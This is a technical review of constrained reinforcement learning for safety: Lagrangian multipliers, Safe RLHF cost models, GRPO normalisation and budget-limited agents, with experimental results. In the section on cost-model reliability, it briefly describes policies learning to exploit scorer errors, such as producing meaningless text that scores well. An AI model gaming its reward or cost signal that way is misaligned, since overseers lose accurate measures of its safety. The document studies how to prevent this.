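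The Car results are similar. SafePO's unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 32.6 at a cost of 59, and its PPO-Lagrangian earned 14.6 at a cost of 10. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a Lagrangian version of SAC that earned 36.7 within the cost limit. Like PPO-Lagrangian, it adjusts a multiplier, but it also reuses old data and predicts the whole distribution of future reward and cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also retuned OmniSafe's algorithms before comparing them with their own, which improved several of them, notably on the Button tasks.

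PID control can lower cost with one base algorithm and raise it with another. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) used several existing methods as baselines, so they had no stake in which of them did best. On the Ant velocity task, PID control lowered SAC's average cost from 13.7 to 4.6. With TD3, another algorithm that reuses old data, it raised cost from 23.9 to 40.5, well over the limit of 25. TD3's reward also rose, from 1,613 to 2,948.

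An agent can also have a low cost because it has barely started the task. Tetteh and Fleming tested 11 methods on FormulaOne, Safety-Gymnasium's racing track. None of the policies they evaluated completed even the first stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just driven a shorter distance.

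## How does Safe RLHF apply these methods to language models?

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model with PPO-Lagrangian, using a learned helpfulness score as the reward and a learned harm score as the cost. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models to write the answers people prefer.

RLHF starts from a language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the preferred one tends to score higher. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that raters prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is $\sigma(R(y_1) - R(y_2))$, where $R$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, trains the language model to write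 answers with high scores. A penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, called the reference model, discourages the language model from producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

The language model is the policy, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an episode is one complete answer.

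### Separate judgements of help and harm

Raters who give a single overall preference between two responses have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal, so two careful raters may disagree about which is better.

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first labelled each answer safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers once for each quality. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

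The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train the cost model $C$, whose loss for a pair of answers is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\bigr) \;-\; \log\sigma\bigl(s_1 C(y_1)\bigr) \;-\; \log\sigma\bigl(s_2 C(y_2)\bigr)$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer, and each label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term compares the two answers' costs, and the other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

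Without the label terms, a cost of zero would have no fixed meaning. Suppose the cost model gives a harmful answer 2 and a safe answer $-1$. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms add 0.44. Raising both scores by 3 leaves the comparison term at 0.05, but the label terms rise to 2.13 because the safe answer now scores 2. Dual ascent compares average cost with a limit, so it needs a fixed zero.

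On test data, the cost model ranked pairs correctly about 75% of the time. It got the safety label right for 96% of answers in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two.

### From a finished answer to individual tokens

The reward model and the cost model each score only the finished answer, so the reward and cost are zero until the last token. The KL penalty applies at every token. Writing $k_t$ for the log of the ratio between the current model's probability for token $t$ and the reference model's, Dai and colleagues split the penalty equally:

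$$\hat r_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

The reason for the split appears when PPO-Lagrangian combines the two and divides by $1+\lambda$:

$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t - \lambda c_t}{1+\lambda} - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

The KL penalty has the same weight for every value of the multiplier $\lambda$. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would be $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, so a multiplier of 9 would reduce it to a tenth of $\beta$.

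PPO needs an advantage for each token, and the cost critic is used to estimate the advantages for cost. The cost model scores finished answers, and its weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning. The cost critic predicts that score from an unfinished answer, and its training continues as the policy changes. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this part of the algorithm explicitly, with one critic for reward and another for cost.

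Suppose someone asks for help breaking into a house, and the cost critic predicts a cost of 0 from the prompt. If the answer opens with "Sure, first", the prediction might rise to 3. Those opening tokens then get a positive cost advantage, although the cost model has not yet scored the answer. The advantages of early tokens depend heavily on such predictions, because at a trace parameter of 0.95 the final score would have a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier.

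PPO clips the reward and cost terms separately, and the multiplier then changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C - d)$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores, $d$ is the cost limit and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. (Dai and colleagues write the limit as $-d$.) The extra $\lambda_k$ makes this rule slow when the multiplier is small and fast when it is large. At $\alpha = 0.04$, with cost stuck 2 above the limit, the multiplier needs about 114 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only 13 more to pass 10. Like the log-space rule described earlier, it can be slow to recover after a long safe period.

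Safe RLHF uses six networks, compared with four in ordinary RLHF with PPO. The six are the policy, the reference model, the reward model, the cost model and two critics.

### The 2023 experiments

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They ran the procedure for three rounds. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model, gathered new human judgements, and trained a new reward model and cost model. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and $-3$ afterwards.

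On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In direct comparisons, human judges put the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

The prompts, the preference data and the limit all changed between rounds, so these results don't show how much the multiplier contributed. In one of two more informative experiments, Dai and colleagues collected a single overall preference for each pair of first-round answers and trained with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

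The other experiment replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight on cost, set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. Even with a weight of 1 or 2, the resulting model beat Alpaca-7B in GPT-4's comparisons less often than the Safe RLHF model did.

It is a bit surprising that no fixed weight matched Safe RLHF. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that with a KL penalty, each multiplier has exactly one optimal policy:

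$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and the average cost of this policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The KL penalty thus breaks the ties that made fixed weights fail in the two-action example, and some fixed weight should meet the limit exactly. The seven weights, spread over four orders of magnitude, may not have included it. If so, the multiplier's advantage for language models is that it reaches a good weight during a single run.

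The same paper finds the weight $\lambda$ without training the language model. It samples answers from a frozen model, finds $\lambda$ by binary search, and then uses $R - \lambda C$ to choose the best of several answers to each new prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave a weight of 0.6.

### Images as well as text

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Simple safe-or-harmful labels worked poorly because annotators paid attention to different parts of an image. The new dataset therefore grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe, and still ranks answers separately for helpfulness and safety.

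Ji and colleagues found training highly unstable. When it stalled, they often couldn't tell whether the cause was the data, the settings or the constrained method. To stabilise training, they added what they call a budget bound, and they report that the final method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. They also trained a separate filter that rejects unsafe answers and has the model try again. Five rounds of filtering improved safety by 40.9% on average, so it is probably worth comparing constrained training with a filter before adopting it.

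### Can safe answers offset harmful ones?

Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this with a limit on average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible answer.

The cost model's scores can be negative, which makes averaging riskier than in the robot benchmarks, because the low score of a very polite refusal can offset the high score of a dangerous answer to someone else. In a two-prompt example from Peng and colleagues, one answer scores $-10$ and the other scores 5. The average is $-2.5$, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its answers are harmful.

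Rectified policy optimization (RePO) counts only the harmful part of each score, $\max(0, C)$. It trains the model on helpfulness and adds the cost penalty only for harmful answers. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. "Safe" is the share of answers the judge rated safe.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
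|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
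| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF's version of Llama-3.2-3B had an average cost of $-6.92$, well within a limit of zero, but the cost model classified 23% of its answers as harmful. The Llama results are a fairer comparison than the Alpaca-7B results because Peng and colleagues trained the Llama models for every method themselves, whereas for Alpaca-7B they used models that the other groups had published.

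RePO's multiplier can never fall, just like the multiplier in the kitchen-robot experiment with a cost limit of zero. Even occasional harmful answers eventually raise it to its cap, after which RePO applies a fixed penalty to harmful answers.

A simpler remedy is to assign a cost of 1 to every harmful answer and 0 to every safe one. The average cost is then the share of answers that are harmful, and an especially safe answer gets the same cost as any other safe answer. Harmful answers could still cluster on one topic, such as self-harm, unless each topic has its own limit. The multi-constraint Lagrangian that Li and colleagues use for language models would allow separate limits.

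*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of averages: a model can meet the limit on the training sample by luck. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, trains against a stricter limit and then tests the finished model on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With 4,000 test answers, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the measured average cost would have to be at least 0.2 below the limit.

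In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. All 30 models passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would detect an unsafe one.

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers average cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. The guarantee may be statistically sound, but safety labels don't determine what its threshold of zero means, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone and leaves out Safe RLHF's label terms. Adding 5 to every cost score would leave the training loss unchanged but could turn a passing model into a failing one.

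*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. The method sorts the new model's costs and the reference model's costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and requires the total improvement to exceed a set amount. The resulting models were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. However, the total leaves out ranks where the cost rose. If the lower 90% of costs each fall by 2, the total is 1.8 (90% of 2), which would satisfy a requirement of 1 even if the highest 10% rose. The method can also give more weight to the highest costs, which seems necessary if the aim is to prevent rare, severe harm.

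### How reliable is the cost model?

Safe RLHF's cost model has to judge the meaning of text, whereas a robot simulator can usually count collisions exactly. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. For example, it marked as unsafe an answer that said picking a lock without a lockpick wasn't realistic and advised calling a locksmith.

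They then collected 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. Its cost model classified only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. In contrast, Peng and colleagues found that a cost model from the same project classified 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's answers as safe. The prompts differed, but such a large gap suggests that the two groups may also have applied the scores differently.

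Pandit and colleagues also blame the comparisons in the loss. When two answers are both safe, the comparison still pushes up the cost of the less safe one, possibly past zero. They point out that $k$ answers to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels.

This counting argument doesn't apply to the loss as Dai and colleagues write it, because that loss has two label terms for every comparison, however many answers there are. If the model could fit each score freely and the rankings agreed with the labels, no safe answer would score above zero. A real network can't fit every score, so the keyword errors are still possible, but they aren't evidence that the comparisons cause them.

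Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on 2,500 labelled answers instead of using comparisons. Dai and colleagues had tried a safety classifier as the source of cost in 2023 and found that it reduced harm much less effectively than their combined loss. The two classifiers used different data and scales (Pandit and colleagues' scores lie between 0 and 1), so neither result establishes which kind of cost model is better.

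Even a cost model that ranks answers well can make the multiplier enforce the wrong limit. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that if the scores are too high by $b$ on average, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap enforces a limit of $d - b$ instead of $d$. Han trained a model that reads images and text with two separate costs, the probability of harm and the probability of refusal, each with a limit of 10%. On harmless requests, the scorer reported a refusal rate of 18% when the true rate was 2%. The effective limit on refusals was therefore $-6\%$, which no model can meet. The multiplier on refusals kept climbing and pushed the model to answer requests it should have declined.

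Correcting the scores with a few hundred labelled answers fixed this. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, 8.9% of answers were harmful without limits, 7.6% with limits on the raw scores and 4.8% with limits on the corrected scores. Han used GRPO, which has no critic, but the argument about bias applies to any method that compares average scores with a limit.

The policy can also learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Peng and colleagues warn that a language model may produce meaningless text that scores well, and they rescale the reward and cost terms to reduce the risk. An evaluation that uses the same cost model can't detect this. In their table, the cost model rated Safe RLHF much more favourably than GPT-4 did, but it also rated the starting models more favourably, and GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the policy exploited the cost model.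 Safe RLHF's main protection is to collect fresh human judgements of the latest model's answers and train a new cost model in each round, which is effective but expensive.

### Is an adjusted multiplier necessary?

Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit, an exact penalty like the one in P3O. They prove that the excess is at most $\epsilon$ if the penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward, or at least twice that if rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$. If rewards range from 0 to 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 this way requires a weight of at least 100. In practice they chose a moderate weight by experiment, so the "certifiable" guarantee may not cover the model they trained.

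Human judges compared the new model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won 54.4% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59.5% for harmlessness. On 120 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, 106 of the new model's answers were judged safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. However, the cost model that judged these answers had also been used to train the new model.

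The human comparisons are better evidence, but the new model differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty, so the improvement could come entirely from the cost model. An experiment that combined the new cost model with the adjusted multiplier would show whether the fixed penalty contributed. The fixed penalty also limits only the average cost, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

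### Training without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs with an ordinary supervised loss. It needs no reward model, critic or newly generated answers during training. SACPO uses this kind of training for harmlessness and helpfulness in turn, and balances them with a hand-tuned setting. SafeDPO turns the Safe RLHF problem into a single supervised one.

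These methods need less compute, but their results are uneven. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged SACPO's version of Alpaca-7B safer than Safe RLHF's. On Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO improved helpfulness more than any other method but left the average cost at 4.12, above the limit of zero. SACPO doesn't measure the cost of the model's new answers during training, so it can't detect when they exceed the limit.

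*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* includes a more recent comparison, also on Llama-3.2-3B. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,024 test prompts, ahead of SafeDPO. One of the two judges was a pair of reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, which might have biased its scores towards Safe RLHF, but GPT-4o-mini, the other judge, also ranked Safe RLHF first.

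### One prompt and one answer

Safe RLHF trains only on single-turn conversations of one prompt and one answer, a restriction that Dai and colleagues list as a limitation. PPO treats each token as an action, but the action only adds that token to the text. No user replies, no program runs and no file changes before the cost model scores the answer. The cost critic therefore only has to predict how the language model will finish its answer. If the language model could run a command partway through, the critic would also have to predict what the command would do.

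## What changes when the critic is replaced by group comparisons?

Many developers train language models without a critic, by comparing several attempts at the same task. The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics problems. Developers can add a Lagrange multiplier to GRPO, but the way GRPO scales its comparisons can then strengthen, weaken or cancel the penalty on cost.

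### How GRPO works

For each prompt, the current policy produces a group of $G$ attempts, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

If three of four answers to a problem are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of $+0.58$ and the wrong one gets $-1.73$. The policy then trains on PPO's clipped objective, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

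The group's mean reward replaces the critic's estimate of the policy's average reward on the prompt. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for the change. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and a 7-billion-parameter critic trained with Adam needs roughly 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser state. The reward model also usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic to be accurate at every earlier token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek later used GRPO for its far larger V3 model. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) found that a similar group-based method matched or exceeded PPO on standard benchmarks.

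The main drawback is that every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. Suppose an answer solves a problem in 300 harmless tokens and then insults the user in the last ten. GRPO penalises all 310 tokens equally, whereas a good cost critic would assign most of the penalty to the insult. The misplaced penalties add noise, though they tend to cancel over many groups because the harmless tokens also appear in attempts without an insult, where their advantage has the opposite sign.

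*DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step, so that a token's advantage depends only on the steps that end after it. This restores some of the lost detail but requires a model that can score unfinished answers.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of a group-based estimate depends on the group's size and on how varied its rewards are. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group is uninformative.

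### The shared denominator

The obvious way to add a cost is to compute the penalised reward $S_i = R_i - \lambda C_i$ for each attempt and normalise that:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S}$$

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show why this causes trouble. Let $Z^R_i$ and $Z^C_i$ be the reward and cost after normalising each separately. The formula above is then the same as

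$$A_i = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z^R_i \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z^C_i, \qquad \sigma_S^2 = \sigma_R^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_C^2 - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(R, C)$$

The denominator $\sigma_S$ depends on the multiplier $\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ also changes the weight on reward and, when there are several costs, the weight on every other cost.

Suppose an agent must obey two rules, and its four attempts turn out as follows:

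| Attempt | Reward | Breaks rule A | Breaks rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns for reward, rule A and rule B each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated. With both multipliers at 1, all three have an effective weight of 0.58. If rule A's multiplier rises to 4, its weight rises to 0.94, but the weights on reward and rule B both fall to 0.24. Rule B's penalty then has less than half its previous effect, even though its own multiplier and costs haven't changed.

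Within this one group, reward and rule B still have equal weight, because the denominator scales the whole update. The distortion appears when the algorithm adds up many groups. In a group where no attempt breaks rule A, rule A's multiplier has no effect, and rule B keeps a weight of 0.71. The penalty for breaking rule B therefore depends on whether another attempt at the same task broke rule A.

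The multiplier cancels completely when only the cost varies. If all the attempts earn the same reward, then $\sigma_S = \lambda\sigma_C$, and the effective weight on cost is 1 whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 100. A small multiplier therefore has far too much effect in such a group, and increasing it has no further effect.

Han found a case of this in the image-and-text model described earlier. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability of harm, and the cost was based on the same probability, so a larger multiplier mostly increased the size of the differences between attempts. GRPO's division then cancelled that increase. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers to test prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% under GRPO with no limit. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch did little better, because a larger multiplier then shrank the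 advantages on harmless prompts.

### Normalising separately

Girgis and colleagues normalise reward and cost first and combine them afterwards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

In the example with two rules, raising rule A's multiplier from 1 to 4 now leaves the other two weights at 1. (Their experiments use softmax weights, so raising one still lowers the others, but the change is the same in every group.)

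The remedy also introduces a distortion, because it divides cost differences by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, this multiplies the differences by about 4 if one attempt breaks a rule, but by only 2 if half of them do. The multiplier therefore no longer sets a fixed penalty per unit of cost, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not exactly follow the original Lagrangian.

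Another option is Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that its update matches the Lagrangian's gradient on average, apart from a constant factor of $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of the attempt. That division is a particular problem when the cost is length, because a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 1,000.

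Han tested both remedies with the corrected scores. Separate normalisation gave the 4.8% reported earlier. Without any division, harmful answers fell from 13.1% to 6.1%, and the model moved only about half as far from its starting point.

Combining first can still work. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average length of a model's answers this way. On four mathematics benchmarks, its model averaged 50.3% correct with 2,462 tokens per answer, compared with 51.1% and 5,176 tokens before training. The cost was the fraction by which an answer exceeded 2,000 tokens, and the multiplier was capped at about 1. Unlike a softmax weight, the multiplier can also fall to exactly zero. With a softmax weight, a cost that no longer needs a penalty can still dominate groups with equal rewards. I suspect this explains part of the difference between the two papers' results.

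### Experiments with Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first used a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal. Stepping on lava, which covers 20% of the tiles, and letting the battery fall below 10% each have a cost. The limit on each was 1%. Over five training runs, combining the reward and costs before normalising drove both costs close to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and learning was unstable. With separate normalisation, costs rose towards the limits as the multipliers adjusted, and training was steadier.

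The effect is even clearer in an experiment with fixed weights. When reward and cost were combined before normalisation, a weight of just 0.01 on lava reduced lava visits almost to their minimum. With separate normalisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose. This fits the cancellation described above, since the only reward is for reaching the goal, and in many groups the attempts probably all succeed or all fail.

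The second test used NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, with a 3-billion-parameter model that planned four seconds of driving at a time. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. NAVSIM scores each scene from 0 to 1, and a serious violation sets the scene's score to zero. The benchmark's first stage uses real scenes, and its second uses synthetic ones in which the car starts from a poor position or angle.

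| Method | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO with the benchmark score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | **0.536** |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | **0.774** | 0.516 |

Using the benchmark score as the reward made the model worse than before training. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark giving a zero after any serious violation, which hides how well the model did otherwise.

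When reward and cost were combined before normalisation, the weight on staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum. Progress along the route stayed high, but the model never reached the compliance target. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. It was still only 92.8% in the first stage of testing, so the limit did not hold on new scenes.

PPO-Lagrangian produced a more cautious driver than separately normalised GRPO. In the second stage, it avoided at-fault collisions in 89.5% of scenes, compared with 85.3%, but made less progress. Which is better depends partly on how NAVSIM weighs progress against safety.

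The third test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints set minimum rates for correct answers, correct formatting and whole-number results. The required rate of correct answers was 75% for the smallest model, 90% for the middle one and 95% for the largest. This table gives the percentage of correct test answers, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

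| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4 (347) | 64.0 (247) | 71.2 (293) |
| 3 billion | 64.2 (753) | 75.1 (335) | 80.2 (350) |
| 7 billion | 89.1 (328) | 73.1 (120) | 88.7 (257) |

With the largest model, combining first gave very short answers, and more than a quarter of them were wrong. PPO-Lagrangian was marginally more accurate than separately normalised GRPO at this size, but its answers were 28% longer. PPO-Lagrangian did much worse with the two smaller models. At 3 billion parameters, its answers were more than twice as long as GRPO's, and only 76% had the right format. This suggests that training went badly, so the result may be weak evidence about critics in general.

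All the methods fell short of the required accuracy on test questions, although Girgis and colleagues say the models met it on the training questions. They describe the drop as small, but it was about 10 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter GRPO model.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate normalisation to a robot arm that follows written instructions. The arm completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. When obstacles were placed differently from those in training, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. *SafeDojo* also trains the robot inside a learned video simulator, so its lead in the first setting may not come from the normalisation.

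### When every attempt breaks the limit

Separate normalisation doesn't help when all the attempts in a group have the same cost. Lamb and colleagues analyse this problem for agents with a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens. Suppose the limit is 10 steps, and four attempts at a task all fail after 11, 13, 16 and 24 steps. A per-violation penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from each attempt's reward and therefore from the group mean, so every advantage is zero however large $\lambda$ is.

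If the 24-step attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been $+0.75$ and the others' $-0.25$. Training would then have reinforced the attempt that exceeded the limit by the most, without penalizing the violation.

A penalty that grows with the size of the violation still distinguishes the attempts. Lamb and colleagues use half the fraction by which an attempt exceeds the limit, up to a maximum of 0.5. For four failed attempts, the two penalties give these advantages:

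| Steps used | Per-violation penalty | Advantage | Graded penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| 13 | $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| 16 | $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 24 | $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The policy now learns to prefer 11 steps to 24, although both exceed the limit. The signal disappears again if all four attempts use at least 20 steps, because each then receives the maximum penalty.

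Groups in which every attempt exceeds the limit are common early in training if the limit is tight. If 90% of attempts exceed it, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. The measured cost is far above the target, so dual ascent keeps raising the multiplier $\lambda$, even though this has no effect on these groups. When a group finally contains an attempt within the limit, the penalty separates it from the others by the full accumulated $\lambda$. Lamb and colleagues therefore cap the per-violation penalty at 0.5. Even with the graded penalty added, a successful attempt over the limit never scores below a failed one within it.

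The per-violation penalty is still useful in mixed groups because it separates an attempt that uses 10 steps from one that uses 11, which the graded penalty barely distinguishes. Lamb and colleagues therefore combine the two penalties.

### Is a learned cost critic still needed?

A cost critic would only partly solve the problem of groups in which every attempt breaks the limit. If the policy breaks it 90% of the time, an accurate critic predicts a cost of 0.9 at the start. Each of four violating attempts then has a cost 0.1 above the prediction, so the policy learns a little from all of them, while the group comparison gives them all zero advantage. Without division by the standard deviation, mixed groups make up for this on average, so the group method is less efficient but not biased. If the policy breaks the limit every time, a perfect critic predicts a cost of 1 throughout and its advantages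 are also zero, so only a graded cost helps.

Sharing one network between the critics limits the extra compute and memory needed to predict cost. For the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained one additional 3-billion-parameter network for PPO-Lagrangian, with a small output layer for the reward and one for each constraint. A critic that predicted only reward would therefore need most of the same compute and memory.

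The results show that group comparisons can compete with learned critics when each attempt is a single answer or a four-second plan. The critic still had some value, since PPO-Lagrangian led in the harder driving stage and was about level on maths with the largest model. The tables don't include the spread between training runs, so gaps such as 0.536 to 0.516 are hard to interpret.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, train a hybrid vehicle controller on a task that lasts 3,605 steps. The only constraint is that the battery must end within 0.2 percentage points of a 55% charge. Late in training, their critic-free method met this target in 75.4% of attempts, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. They argue that a critic's errors compound when it has to carry a single final signal back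 through thousands of steps.

Unlike ordinary GRPO, Rownak and colleagues' method compares what 48 attempts earn from each time step onwards, so an attempt's advantage can change from step to step. This is possible because every attempt has the same length and faces the same driving conditions, which is rarely true of a language model's attempts. The method also differs in ranking attempts by how far they miss the target, which gives a signal even when they all miss. The researchers tuned the method's settings extensively, but an untuned version still met the target 58.1% of the time in one run.

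A cost critic therefore isn't necessary for enforcing a limit, and for short answers I would start without one. It should be most useful when a harmful action occurs partway through a long attempt and most of the other actions don't contribute to the harm. None of these experiments tests that case directly, and the vehicle result suggests that a critic may be least accurate on long tasks like these.

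## What happened when these methods were tried on multi-turn agents?

Lagrange multipliers have brought multi-turn language agents' use of resources, such as steps or vouchers, close to a set limit. The evidence for using multipliers to limit harm comes mainly from robots that follow written instructions.

### Budgets for steps, calls and tokens

In October 2026, Lamb and colleagues, from Apple and the University of Oxford, compared ten ways of teaching an agent to stay within a budget. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. In BabyAI, it reads descriptions of a grid world and replies with moves. The cost was always the number of turns (which they call steps), app calls or generated tokens.

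Each agent learned to manage one resource at six different budgets. On AppWorld, the larger model's step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. The prompt stated the total budget, and after every turn the agent saw how much remained. This information alone helped little. With 36 steps, the untrained 9B model solved only 37% of tasks within budget, and the untrained 4B model solved 19%.

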